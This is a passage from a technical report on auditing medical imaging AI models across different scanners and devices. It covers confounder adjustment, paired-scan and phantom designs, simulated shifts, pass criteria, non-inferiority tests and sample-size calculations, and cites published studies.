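If a model misses more cancers on one make of machine than on another, the cause may be the machine or other differences, such as which patients were scanned on it. Hospitals do not assign patients to machines at random. A mobile unit, for example, may visit an area where most people are older. Auditors can isolate the effect of the device by adjusting the results for the differences they know about, or by collecting images of the same patients on each machine.

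### Adjusting for different patients

Dense breast tissue and tumors both look white on a mammogram, so cancers in dense breasts are harder to find. Suppose a model flags 90% of cancers in non-dense breasts and 70% in dense breasts, regardless of which of two devices took the image. Each device has imaged 100 women with cancer, but 20 of those imaged on device A have dense breasts, compared with 60 of those imaged on device B.

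| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged cancers in non-dense breasts | 72 of 80 | 36 of 40 |
| Flagged cancers in dense breasts | 14 of 20 | 42 of 60 |
| Crude sensitivity | 86% | 78% |
| Standardized sensitivity | 82% | 82% |

The crude figures differ by eight points although the device has no effect. Breast density is a confounder here, because it affects sensitivity and also differs between the two groups of women. Standardization removes its influence by giving both devices the same mix of patients on paper:

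$$Se_d^{\text{std}} = \sum_k w_k\, Se_{d,k}, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

$Se_{d,k}$ is the sensitivity on device d in subgroup k, and $w_k$ is the subgroup's share of a reference population, which is the same for every device. If 40% of the cancers in the reference population are in dense breasts, the result for both devices is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82%. The weights for sensitivity must come from women with cancer, and those for specificity from healthy women. A hospital would normally use its own patients as the reference.

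The choice of weights matters more when a device affects the model's performance for some patients and not others. If the model found only 60% of cancers in dense breasts on device B, its overall sensitivity would be two percentage points lower than on device A using A's mix of patients, and six points lower using B's. Auditors should therefore report the subgroup results alongside the standardized figure.

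The method corrects only for recorded variables. If the women on device B also had smaller tumors but nobody recorded tumor size, part of the gap would remain. The method also needs enough cases from every device in every subgroup. Another problem arises when the device affects the variable used for the adjustment. Software often measures density from the mammogram, so a new machine could change a woman's density group even if her breasts had not changed. Using a density reading from an earlier examination on the old machine would avoid this.

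### Routine data and equipment changes

Collecting better-matched images reduces the need for adjustment. The usual designs differ in what they hold constant.

| Design | What stays the same | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Routine data from several sites | The model | Patients, staff and diagnostic practice differ along with the device |
| Before and after an equipment change | The hospital and the area it serves | Anything else that changed at the same time |
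| The same patient or slide on several machines | The patient and the disease | Small samples, and changes between one scan and the next |
| Phantom | The object | The object lacks real anatomy and disease |
| Simulated image changes | Everything except the chosen change | No real device may alter images in that way |

Routine data are the easiest to collect, but they do the least to isolate the effect of the device. *Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical whole-slide images* tests a model that grades a tumor marker in stained tissue. The images came from three institutions, each using a single scanner of a different model, so no weighting can separate the effect of the scanner from that of the institution. Even the scanner's effect may be specific to one machine rather than common to all scanners of that model. *Enhancing liver fibrosis measurement* points out that color differences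 between scanners can come from the hardware or from the color calibration of a particular machine.

Comparing sites could mislead an auditor about the effect of the scanner. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, researchers tested a model that detects a lung cancer biomarker. They rescanned slides from one health system to get images from three makes of scanner, and the model's AUC was 0.870, 0.877 and 0.884. At two other institutions it was 0.772 and 0.808. An auditor with one scanner per site might have blamed the equipment for a drop of up to about 0.1, although AUC varied by little more than 0.01 across the three scanners at the first site. The outside institutions may have used worse equipment, and they supplied only 95 and 76 slides, so chance could explain part of the drop. But differences in patients, slide preparation or diagnosis are at least as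 plausible.

Comparing results from before and after an equipment change keeps the hospital the same. *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* (Highton, Chong and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which upgrades to MRI hardware and software distorted measurements of brain volume in studies that followed people over time. The weakness of this design is that the hospital may have made other changes in the same month, such as hiring new staff or starting to invite younger women for screening.

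A second hospital that kept its equipment can reveal such trends. Suppose the invented clinic's recall rate rises from 6.5% to 16.5% after it replaces its scanner, while a neighboring clinic with an unchanged scanner goes from 6% to 8%. The estimated effect of the new scanner is the difference between the two changes:

$$(16.5 - 6.5) - (8 - 6) = 8 \text{ percentage points}$$

This assumes that both clinics would have followed the same trend if neither had bought a scanner. The assumption is easier to defend when several machines change on different dates and the results jump each time, as they did after the software update in Grampian.

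### The same slide on several scanners

Scanning the same slide on several machines removes the differences between patients altogether. Suppose a measurement, such as a model's score, has a standard deviation of 10 between slides and 2 between repeat scans of one slide. If the auditors scan different slides on two machines, the variance of the estimated machine effect is proportional to 10² + 2² = 104. If they scan the same slides on both, the differences between slides cancel out and the variance is proportional to only 2² = 4. Using different slides would therefore take 26 times as many slides per machine to reach the same precision.

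Comparing images of the same tissue can reveal scanner differences that are hard to see when all the images are pooled. For *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 48 slides of stained tissue on five machines from four manufacturers and cut out ten matching regions from each slide, which gave 480 samples and 2,400 images. They first plotted the colors of all the images by scanner, without matching images of the same tissue. The colors overlapped so much that the scanners could seem to hardly differ. They then measured how far each image differed from the image of the same tissue on one reference machine. In this comparison, three of the other four scanners were clearly distinct in color, and a general-purpose image network separated all four.

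Ryu and colleagues also tested how much these differences affect a model. They trained a network to outline cancer and the tissue around it, using slides from two of the five scanners, and compared its outlines of the same region from different scanners. Their measure was the Dice score:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|X \cap Y|}{|X| + |Y|}$$

X and Y are the areas in the two outlines, and the score is 100% if they match exactly. Across the ten possible pairs of scanners, the average was 84.9%, but the worst pair reached only 75.6%. The worst pair matters because an average can hide one scanner whose images the model handles badly. These figures come from a small research network. The ten regions from one slide are also more alike than regions from ten patients, so the effective sample is smaller than 480. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) reports that large general-purpose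 pathology models also gave scanner-dependent results on a multi-scanner collection.

*Deep Learning Predicts EGFR Mutation Status from Histology Images* is the closest example to an audit. The study tested a model that predicts whether a tumor carries an EGFR mutation. It kept the model and its threshold fixed and imaged 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners, using two magnifications on one of them. Predictions from five of the six scanners agreed in 90.4% of cases, whether or not the sixth agreed. Changing only the magnification on a single scanner left 92.9% of predictions unchanged, so a scanner's settings can affect predictions as well as its make. Without this comparison, an auditor might attribute all the disagreement to differences between manufacturers.

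Scores from different scanners correlated at between 0.867 and 0.951, but correlation does not detect a uniform shift. If one scanner gave every patient a score exactly 20 points higher than another did, the correlation would still be 1, and the number of flagged patients could double.

Pairing scans of the same slide never isolates the effect of the device perfectly. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* compared 1,152 slides on five scanners, but not all the scans were made at the same time. The researchers had to restain 39 sections that were too pale before using the last three scanners, so they also rescanned those slides on the first two and found similar results for 38 of the 39. This check is worth copying because the effect of a fresh stain could otherwise be mistaken for a scanner effect.

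The design suits pathology because a slide can go through a scanner many times. A second mammogram or CT scan purely for an audit would expose the patient to more radiation. MRI doesn't use ionizing radiation, but repeat scans still take up the patient's time and machine time.

### Phantoms

Auditors can scan a phantom on any machine as often as they like, and they know exactly what it contains. In *Machine Learning based Analysis for Radiomics Features Robustness in Real-World Deployment Scenarios*, Khan, Bernatz and colleagues (2025) used a phantom made of kiwis, limes, apples and onions, four of each. They imaged it with five MRI sequences, which are ways of running the scanner that produce different contrast in the image. A program reduced each item to 107 numbers describing its shape, brightness and texture. Classifiers then had to identify the type of fruit or vegetable from these numbers.

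Earlier phantom work had identified eight of the 107 numbers as stable across all five sequences. Khan and colleagues trained classifiers on one sequence and tested them on a very different one. Classifiers that used only those eight numbers kept an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) above 0.86, while the score fell to 0.29 with all 107. The fruit had not changed, so the loss must have come from the imaging and the classifiers' response to it. Careless positioning is ruled out as the main explanation because the eight-number classifiers still averaged 0.98 when the researchers repositioned and rescanned the fruit within each sequence.

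Khan and colleagues are less consistent about the size of the loss with all 107 numbers. Their abstract gives 40%, but their results imply about 70% and their discussion implies 48%. The experiment also compares sequences rather than scanners, and two sequences can differ far more than two scanners running the same sequence. An auditor can use a phantom in the same way to check whether a change in imaging alters a model's output, but scans of sixteen pieces of fruit cannot show how many tumors a hospital would miss. A commercial product might also respond unusually to a phantom, which is unlike anything in its training data.

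### Simulated image changes

Auditors can simulate a change of device without using a second machine. They take images with known diagnoses, alter them by computer and run the same model on both versions. Each patient serves as their own comparison, and the auditors can vary one image property at a time.

Soliman (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, applied this design to a model that finds lung nodules, small spots that can be early cancers. The model was a public research model standing in for a product, although the paper's title describes the method as post-deployment validation. Soliman added random noise to 21 CT scans to imitate a lower radiation dose, and averaged neighboring slices to imitate thicker ones. The model found 57 of 126 nodules (a sensitivity of 45.2%) in the original scans, 52 or 53 at the two simulated doses, 52 with 3 mm slices and 33 (26.2%) with 5 mm slices.

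Soliman reports that the loss of sensitivity persisted at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 and concludes that it does not depend on the threshold. But a uniform fall in scores would also lower sensitivity at every fixed threshold, and a new threshold could then restore it. An auditor would need the number of false alarms, which Soliman does not give, to tell whether the scores shifted or the model became worse at ranking positive cases above negative ones.

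The low starting sensitivity of 45% is also puzzling. Soliman treats the 21 scans as external data, but the developers trained the model on LUNA16, a collection that Highton and colleagues describe as drawn from the same database. Some of the test scans may therefore have been training scans, and such a low sensitivity on scans the model had already seen would suggest a fault in the setup. The differences between conditions are more reliable than the absolute sensitivities, because every condition used the same scans and setup.

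In *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts*, Basu (2026) tested how well Meta's Segment Anything model outlined the spleen on 1,051 slices from 41 CT scans. Ten simulated changes to the images, including blur, noise, altered contrast and lower resolution, had almost no effect. The average Dice score was 0.9145 on the original slices and fell by at most 0.0011. The stronger blur raised the score by 0.0076, perhaps because it smoothed away distracting noise.

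That stability is partly due to the test's design. Segment Anything needs a hint about what to outline, and Basu supplied a box drawn around the correct outline for every slice. A real change of scanner might disrupt the step that places the box, which Basu deliberately left out to isolate the rest of the model. Basu describes the ten changes as simulating differences between scanners, but the experiment included no second scanner to check this against. It supports the narrower claim that these ten changes hardly affect the model's outline of a spleen when the model is given a box around it.

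### Why simulated and real shifts can disagree

Let z be the patient's anatomy, d the way a device captures it, and p the processing that follows. The image from a new device B and a simulation made from an image on the old device A are then

$$x_B = p_B(d_B(z)), \qquad \tilde{x} = \tau(p_A(d_A(z)))$$

where τ is the artificial change. The simulation starts from a finished image from device A. It cannot restore detail that A failed to capture, so it cannot show how a model would behave on a sharper machine. It also adds noise after the processing, whereas a real drop in dose creates noise before it, and the manufacturer's software may then suppress or reshape that noise. And a real replacement usually changes sharpness, contrast and noise together.

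Soliman simulated a lower CT dose by adding independent random values to each point of the scan. Real CT noise has a complicated spatial structure, according to Highton and colleagues, who therefore built a simulation based on the physics of the scanner. Soliman's simulation of thicker slices, which averaged neighboring slices, is closer to what a scanner does, so the finding about thick slices is stronger than the finding that the model tolerates a lower dose. But more realism does not always change the result. Highton and colleagues cite an experiment in which a nodule classifier trained with physically realistic noise worked no better than one trained with simple noise.

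Conversely, a model can do well on real external data and badly in simulation. The clearest case is a program that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. Doctors compare bone age with the child's actual age to detect growth disorders. The company 16Bit built the program and won a 2017 competition of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). *Generalizability and Bias in a Deep Learning Pediatric Bone Age Prediction Model* (Beheshtian, Putman and colleagues, 2023) found that the program held up well on external images, although 16% of its estimates on those images had clinically significant errors.

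The same group then altered the images. Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2024) summarize the study, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Deep Learning Bone Age Algorithm*, in an RSNA catalog entry, *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model*. They used 1,425 images from the competition and 1,202 from an external collection, the Digital Hand Atlas. The average error on unaltered images did not differ significantly between the two collections. But 15 of 21 simple changes, such as to rotation, brightness or resolution, significantly increased the error, according to *Stress Testing Deep Learning Models*. Turning the images upside down raised the average error from 6.9 to 45.2 months, according to *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022), AuntMinnie's report from the conference where the group first presented the work.

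These findings are compatible. The external images came from other children, but the collection was carefully curated and probably contained few upside-down or badly exposed hands. A test on external data covers only the shifts present in those data, while a simulation is limited to those the tester thinks of.

Which result matters more depends on how often such images reach the model. A representative of 16Bit raised this question at the conference, and Santomartino conceded that some of the changes were extreme but said that rotated images are not unusual in practice. If one image in 200 arrived upside down, the average error would rise only from 6.9 to about 7.1 months. A study of ordinary patients could easily miss the problem, even though estimates for the affected children would be off by almost four years on average. A hospital could prevent this by checking each image's orientation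 before it reaches the model. The stress test included no such check, so it may exaggerate the danger in a well-run clinic.

Later tests of bone-age models have not settled the question. *Agreement between three state-of-the-art deep learning bone age estimation models* used X-rays of 7,189 children but excluded images with severely bad positioning or exposure, the kind the stress test was about. *Iterations on a Classic* (2024) reports a newer model with an average error of 5.6 months on altered images. Its developers used the same program to alter the training and test images, so the result mostly shows that the model had learned to handle those alterations.

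An auditor who has images from both the old and the new device can check a simulated device change against the real one. If both shift the model's scores by similar amounts and in the same patients, the simulation is a reasonable stand-in for conditions the hospital has not yet encountered. If not, the auditor should rely on the real images.

### Leave-one-device-out testing

Developers often claim that a model will work on unfamiliar devices because it passed a leave-one-device-out test. They train a model on images from every device except one, test it on images from the excluded device, and repeat until each device has been left out once.

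Hindsholm, Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Scanner agnostic large-scale evaluation of MS lesion delineation tool for clinical MRI*, tested a model that outlines the brain lesions of multiple sclerosis. They trained the main model on images from seven types of MRI scanner at one Copenhagen clinic. They then trained seven more models, each without images from a different scanner type, and compared each with the main model on images from the type it had not seen. None of the differences was significant.

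This result is encouraging. Using a single clinic kept the patients and the lesion outlines comparable, but each comparison had only 15 patients, too few to rule out a meaningful loss of performance. Four of the scanners came from Siemens, two from GE and one from Philips. Leaving out a Siemens or GE scanner still left at least one from the same manufacturer in the training data, so only the Philips comparison tested an unfamiliar manufacturer.

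The method also answers a different question from an audit's. If T is the training procedure and $D_1, \dots, D_K$ are the data from K devices, the test for device k uses

$$f_{-k} = T(\text{all data except } D_k), \qquad \text{while the hospital receives} \qquad f = T(D_1, \dots, D_K)$$

The average over the K tests estimates how well models built by the developer's method perform on a new device. No hospital uses any of the models $f_{-k}$. The delivered model was trained on data from more devices than any of them, which should help it, but it could have a weakness that none of them shared. The auditors therefore still have to test the delivered model, even if the leave-one-out result is excellent.

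The same caution applies to experiments that train a separate model for each scanner. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, researchers scanned 112 cases of bone and soft-tissue tumors and their mimics on three makes of scanner, then trained a classifier on each set of images, starting from each of several general-purpose pathology models. When tested on images from a different make than it was trained on, the classifier did noticeably worse with some starting models but stayed accurate with two, TITAN and UNI-v2. These results could help a developer choose a starting model, but they do not show how a finished product behaves.

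For a finished product, the equivalent is a test on a device that the developer never used in training. Auditors can identify such a device only if the developer discloses which devices it used.

### Human readers as a control

In screening programs, people already read every image, and their results can help explain the model's results. Suppose the model's sensitivity is 86% on device A and 78% on device B. If radiologists found 88% of the same cancers on A and 87% on B, the cancers on B were probably not much harder to find, which suggests that the model responds worse to images from device B. If the radiologists' sensitivity also fell by eight points, harder cases would be a likely explanation. In Grampian, the first reader's recall rate held steady when the model began flagging more cases, so a sudden change in the patients was an unlikely cause. In St Gallen, the radiologists did well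 on the Philips images that the model handled poorly.

Human readers are a useful control because they adapt to differences in appearance that can mislead a model. The HER2 study found visible differences in color and noise between its three scanners and reports that these generally do not interfere with a pathologist's interpretation. Comparing readers with the model therefore helps to separate a problem with the model from a problem with the image. If both perform worse on one device, the hospital still needs to investigate the machine, because a blurred image can hide cancers from radiologists and the model alike.

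The comparison is fair only if the radiologists read the images without seeing the model's result, because otherwise their answers will partly follow it. Their sensitivity also looks too high until follow-up has revealed the cancers they missed. A difficult group of patients may also affect radiologists and models to different degrees. If dense breasts lower the radiologists' sensitivity by five points and the model's by twenty, the radiologists' results will understate how much of the model's drop is due to the patients. Auditors can reduce this problem by standardizing both sets of results for density before comparing them.

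### What scores can show before the diagnoses are known

It can take years to learn which patients had cancer, but the model's scores are available on the first day. In a screening program, they reveal more about false alarms than about missed cancers. If π is the share of women with cancer, the share that the model flags is

$$F = \pi \cdot Se + (1 - \pi)(1 - Sp)$$

where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. Suppose 6 in 1,000 women have cancer and the model flags 10% of all women on a new machine. Even without knowing the sensitivity, the auditors can calculate that the false-positive rate lies between 9.5% and 10.1%. But the same 10% is compatible with finding all six cancers or none of them. A program can therefore detect a surge in false alarms within weeks, while a loss of sensitivity may leave no visible trace in the scores.

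Scores from different patients also cannot show why the flag rate changed, since the women on the new machine may simply be at higher risk. Paired scans remove that doubt, and they provide some information about errors as well. If a model answers yes or no and gives different answers for two scans of the same slide, one of the answers must be wrong. With q as the share of slides on which the answers differ, and b as the share on which both are wrong,

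$$\text{error}_A + \text{error}_B = q + 2b \geq q$$

In the lung cancer study, changing the magnification altered 7.1% of the predictions. The model's error rate on the study's specimens must therefore have been at least 3.5% at one of the two magnifications. An auditor can calculate this minimum without knowing the diagnoses.

Agreement does not provide a similar upper limit, because a model can make the same mistake on every scanner. A model that flags nobody would show perfect agreement. Ryu and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they trained their network to give the same outline for differently colored versions of an image. As they increased the reward for consistency, agreement between scanners kept rising, but past a certain point the outlines became less accurate. Auditors can use agreement to decide which devices need diagnosed cases most urgently, but not to estimate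 sensitivity.

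## What should be measured, and how many cases are needed?

An audit of one model on three devices can produce dozens of performance figures, and the auditors have to choose beforehand which ones will determine whether the model passes. They also need enough diagnosed cases to estimate those figures. In breast screening, finding enough cases is the harder problem, because more than a hundred women without cancer attend for every woman who has it.

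### What each measure shows about a device

*Calibration*, a 2019 article on predictive models in medicine, distinguishes between ranking, classification at a threshold and probability calibration. A new device can change some of these and not others, as in the invented clinic. Auditors comparing devices also need to measure the distribution of scores and the share of images that the model cannot process.

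| Measure, for each device | What a worse or changed result suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | The model ranks patients less well, so a new threshold will not fully repair it | A shift that moves every score equally |
| Sensitivity at the threshold in use | The model misses more disease | Whether the scores moved or the ranking got worse |
| Specificity at the threshold in use | The model raises more false alarms | Whether the scores moved or the ranking got worse |
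| Probability calibration | The predicted risks are too high or too low | Poor ranking, if the risks are right on average |
| Score distribution | The images or the patients have changed | Whether the model makes more errors |
| Share of images not processed | Some patients get no result | Errors on the images the model does process |

Whether a model passes the audit should depend on its sensitivity and specificity at the deployed threshold, because these measures most closely reflect what happens to patients. The AUC is mainly useful for choosing a remedy.

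The simplest check of calibration is the observed-to-expected ratio, which divides the number of cancers found by the sum of the predicted risks. If the risks for 10,000 women on a new scanner add up to 120 cancers and only 60 occur, the ratio is 0.5, and the model overstates risk twofold on average. A finer check fits a line for each device d:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_d + b_d \log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

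Here $\hat p$ is the predicted risk and p is the true one. Perfect calibration means $a_d = 0$ and $b_d = 1$. A slope $b_d$ below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. Many products do not predict a risk. The score in St Gallen, for example, expresses the product's certainty relative to an internal database. For such products, auditors can compare the share of women with cancer in each score band across devices.

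The score distribution is the easiest measure to collect, because it needs no diagnoses. In St Gallen, Blum and colleagues report that about two thirds of the Philips examinations scored 4 or less out of 100, while the 25th percentile of the Siemens scores was 4. The share of women flagged differed so much between the two machines that 200 examinations on each would have been enough to detect the difference.

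### Images the model cannot process

The published results from St Gallen cover only the images that the product could process. The study began with 28,016 mammograms. Blum and colleagues excluded 4,256 because they came from a site whose machine was incompatible with the product until September 2023, and another 485 because of other technical problems or incomplete images. Excluding these mammograms, 17% of the original sample, is reasonable in a study of accuracy, but in an audit of devices, a machine on which the product gives no result is itself a finding.

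Products differ in how often they fail. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* (Rothwell, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared four algorithms that predict future cancers, using mammograms that radiologists had judged normal. The images came from two British screening sites, one with Philips machines and one with GE. On the first attempt, the algorithms failed on 1,121, 16, 2 and 337 of 113,663 mammograms. The researchers got the algorithms to work on many of these, in some cases by changing or deleting information stored with the image, and analyzed only mammograms that all four could score. This makes the comparison of rankings fair but leaves the failures out of the accuracy figures. The algorithm with the most failures also had the highest AUC, 0.72, and a hospital that chose it for that reason might have to make the same corrections every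 day.

The effect on sensitivity is easy to calculate. Suppose that 100 women with cancer attend on a new machine, the model cannot process the images of 10, and it flags 81 of the other 90. Its sensitivity is 90% among processed images but 81% among all the women. In general, if u is the share of cancers whose images the model cannot process and Se is its sensitivity on the rest, then the sensitivity for all cancers lies within

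$$(1-u)\,Se \;\leq\; Se_{\text{all}} \;\leq\; (1-u)\,Se + u$$

The lower limit applies if the hospital's system treats a missing result as "no flag", and the upper limit if it flags every unread image. Hospitals may instead send these images to two radiologists, which protects the patients but reduces the time the model saves.

The images that a model does not process are rarely a random sample. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* excluded 4,354 of 50,000 London women (8.7%) under the product's rules, which ruled out implants, technical recalls and any examination without exactly four images. Radiographers may take extra images when a breast does not fit on the detector, so the four-image rule could exclude more women on some machines than on others. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening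 mammograms*, a Danish study from 2023, excluded 8.3% of screens. The excluded screens that the researchers could check showed small but statistically significant differences from the screens they analyzed.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a later study in Grampian, shows how to check whether such a loss matters. The product's exclusion rules ruled out 1,260 examinations, 10.4% of those it received. It never received the images of another 4,992 women, because a coding error ended the mammographer's computer session after 30 minutes of inactivity. The researchers compared these women with the others and found nearly identical results from human reading, with cancer detection rates of 10.2 and 10.3 per 1,000. The error was unrelated to the breast or the machine, so the missing images probably did little harm to the estimates. Auditors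 can make the same comparison for unprocessed images on each device.

### Setting the pass mark

A pass criterion can set a minimum for every device, a maximum gap between devices, or both. For sensitivity, with a minimum m and a maximum gap δ, the two conditions are

$$Se_d \geq m \ \text{ for every device } d, \qquad \max_d Se_d - \min_d Se_d \leq \delta$$

The minimum sensitivity protects patients on the worst device, and the maximum gap limits how much a patient's chance of having her cancer found depends on which machine she gets. Both are needed because a model that finds 60% of cancers on every machine would meet a 5-point limit on the gap, and one that finds 98% on one machine and 86% on another would meet an 85% minimum. Specificity or the recall rate also needs a limit. At its preset threshold in Grampian, Mia would have passed almost any test of sensitivity while recalling nearly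 half the women.

Results from human readers help auditors choose a realistic minimum. In St Gallen, radiologists found 83.8% of the cancers on Siemens machines, 94.3% on Philips and 95.2% on GE, counting cancers that appeared within a year. A minimum of 85% would have been slightly above the radiologists' rate on the Siemens machines and well below it on the other two.

Auditors should compare the minimum with the confidence interval as well as with the estimate. The device passes if the whole interval lies above the minimum and fails if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. The table applies two invented minimums to the St Gallen results at the common threshold.

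| | Cancers | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Minimum of 80% | Minimum of 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 90.5% (81.5–96.1%) | Pass | Inconclusive |
| GE | 21 | 90.5% (69.6–98.8%) | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Philips | 35 | 65.7% (47.8–80.9%) | Inconclusive | Fail |

The estimates for Siemens and GE are the same, but only the Siemens data include enough cancers to pass at 80%. An inconclusive result shouldn't count as a pass, because a hospital could then pass any product by testing it on very few patients.

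*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) points out that chance produces a difference between the best and worst groups even when all the groups perform equally. The same is true of devices. If a model truly finds 90% of cancers on each of three devices and the auditors test 50 cancers per device, the observed gap between the best and worst devices will average about 7 percentage points. With ten devices, it will average about 13. A limit of 5 points on the observed gap would therefore fail most models that perform equally well on every device.

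Average sensitivity over all devices is a poor criterion because each device is weighted by its share of the cancers, so a rarely used device barely affects the result. If one device contributes 10% of the cancers, and the model detects only 40% of those but 90% of the rest, the overall sensitivity is still 85%.

### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

A study that finds no significant difference in a model's results between devices has not shown that there is none, but many such studies conclude that the model is robust. A significance test assumes that there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. Data from only a few cases are seldom enough to do so. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a 2026 article on this error, describes such a result as an absence of evidence for a difference.

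Suppose a model finds 90% of cancers on the old device and 75% on the new one. If the auditors test 35 cancers on each, an ordinary significance test will miss this 15-point loss about six times in ten. If a non-significant result counts as a pass, the model is more likely to pass a smaller audit.

Claiming equivalence because a test found no significant difference is an old mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence, and 59 of them contained this mistake.

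When radiologists and a model assess the same women, a comparison of their cancer detection rates should use a paired test, which counts only the cancers on which they disagreed. On the Philips machine in St Gallen, radiologists found 5.73 cancers per 1,000 women, and the product, at the common threshold, would have found 3.99. Blum and colleagues call this a notable reduction but say that the difference was not significant, giving two overlapping intervals. They may have meant the comparison across all machines, for which they report a p-value of 0.33. On the Philips machine, the product missed 12 cancers that the radiologists had found and flagged 2 that they had missed. An exact paired test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.01.

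A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The auditors first state a margin Δ, the largest loss they would accept on new device B compared with familiar device A. The starting assumption is that the loss is at least that large, and the data have to disprove it:

$$H_0: Se_B \leq Se_A - \Delta, \qquad H_1: Se_B > Se_A - \Delta$$

The auditors calculate a 95% confidence interval for $Se_B - Se_A$, and device B passes if the whole interval lies above −Δ. A small audit produces a wide interval, so device B usually does not pass. An equivalence test sets a limit in both directions, which suits measures such as the recall rate, where a large fall could also be a warning.

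Two breast-imaging studies used almost the same words to report their results across machine makes, but their evidence differed greatly in strength. Rothwell and colleagues call three of their four algorithms "statistically comparable" between Philips and GE machines. The AUCs were 0.71 and 0.72 for the first algorithm, 0.69 and 0.71 for the second, and 0.68 on both makes for the fourth. The study included more than 550 future cancers on each make, and its published intervals imply that the AUC on Philips was lower by at most about 0.04, 0.05 and 0.03. If the largest acceptable loss in AUC were 0.05, the first and fourth algorithms would pass, and the second could pass or fail depending on rounding. The Transpara study by Riveira-Martin and colleagues also found no significant difference between makes, but its interval included a loss of up to 0.07 on Hologic, so it would not meet the same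 margin.

Clinicians should help set the margin because its size affects patients. If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, a loss of 5 points in sensitivity means about 3 more missed cancers for every 10,000 women screened. The reference device should also stay the same from one audit to the next. If each new machine only has to come within 5 points of its predecessor, sensitivity could fall by 15 points over three replacements without a failed test. Non-inferiority to a device on which the model performs badly also means little, which is another reason to keep a minimum level of performance alongside the margin.

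### How many cancers?

Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, give formulas for the number of patients needed to estimate a measure precisely. For sensitivity the formula is

$$N = \frac{Se\,(1-Se)}{SE^2\,\phi}, \qquad SE = \frac{\text{width of the 95\% interval}}{2 \times 1.96}$$

where φ is the share of patients with the disease. They recommend a width of 0.1 or less, meaning an estimate within 5 points either way.

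The Philips machine in St Gallen imaged 5,764 women in two years, of whom 35 had cancer, so φ is 0.0061. If sensitivity is near 90%, a 95% confidence interval 0.1 wide requires an SE of 0.0255, for which the formula gives 139 cancers. Finding that many would take about 22,900 screens, or roughly eight years on that machine. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of precision. The sample sizes here and in the table are calculated from the paper's figures.

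| Precision for a sensitivity near 90% | Cancers | Screens | Years on the Philips machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points | 35 | 5,800 | 2 |
| Within 5 points | 139 | 22,900 | 8 |
| Within 3 points | 385 | 63,400 | 22 |

The number of cancers required grows as sensitivity falls towards 50%. If the true sensitivity were the 65.7% observed in St Gallen, estimating it to within 5 percentage points would take about 347 cancers, or 20 years. The hospital would probably have updated the machine's software or replaced it long before then.

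Some other measures need fewer cases. Estimating a specificity near 90% with the same precision requires only about 139 healthy women, and the Philips machine images that many in under three weeks. About 40 cancers would be enough to estimate an AUC of 0.90 to within 0.05, according to the formula that Whittle and colleagues reproduce. That makes the AUC attractive for small studies, although it does not measure how many cancers the model misses. For calibration, about 77 cancers would give the observed-to-expected ratio a confidence interval from 0.8 to 1.25 if the predictions were right on average. The slope of the calibration line is harder to estimate. *External validation of clinical prediction models*, a simulation study from 2021, found that even 200 patients with the disease and 200 without can give imprecise results, especially for calibration. Riley and colleagues therefore advise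 against rules of thumb in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* and tailor the calculation to the model and setting.

A non-inferiority test between two devices needs still more cases, because both estimates are uncertain. If the true sensitivity is the same on both, the number of cancers required on each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[Se_A(1-Se_A) + Se_B(1-Se_B)\big]}{\Delta^2}$$

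where α is the accepted risk of passing a device whose loss equals the margin, and 1 − β is the chance of passing a device with no loss. The z values come from the normal distribution. With both sensitivities at 90%, α at 2.5%, an 80% chance of passing and a margin of 5 points, the answer is about 565 cancers per device. The Philips machine would need 32 years to supply them. A margin of 10 points lowers the number to about 142.

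Imaging the same patients on both devices greatly reduces the number of cases needed. If the model gives different answers on the two scans for 10% of diseased cases, about 314 cases scanned twice would be enough, compared with 1,130 if the devices scan different patients. Breast screening programs can rarely scan patients twice, so a single program can usually rule out only a very large increase in missed cancers. It can, however, determine within months whether a device causes more false alarms.

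### Two claims from very small samples

Published claims about scanners often rest on far fewer cases than these. In *A multimodal deep learning model for predicting impending rupture*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a model that uses CT scans, blood tests and blood pressure to predict which symptomatic abdominal aortic aneurysms (bulges in the body's main artery) are about to burst. They tested it on 33 patients from the most recent year and divided the results by scanner maker.

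| Scanner maker | Patients | With impending rupture | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE | 16 | 9 | 0.810 (0.533–1.000) |
| Philips | 9 | 2 | 1.000 (1.000–1.000) |
| Neusoft | 5 | 0 | Not calculable |
| Canon | 3 | 3 | Not calculable |

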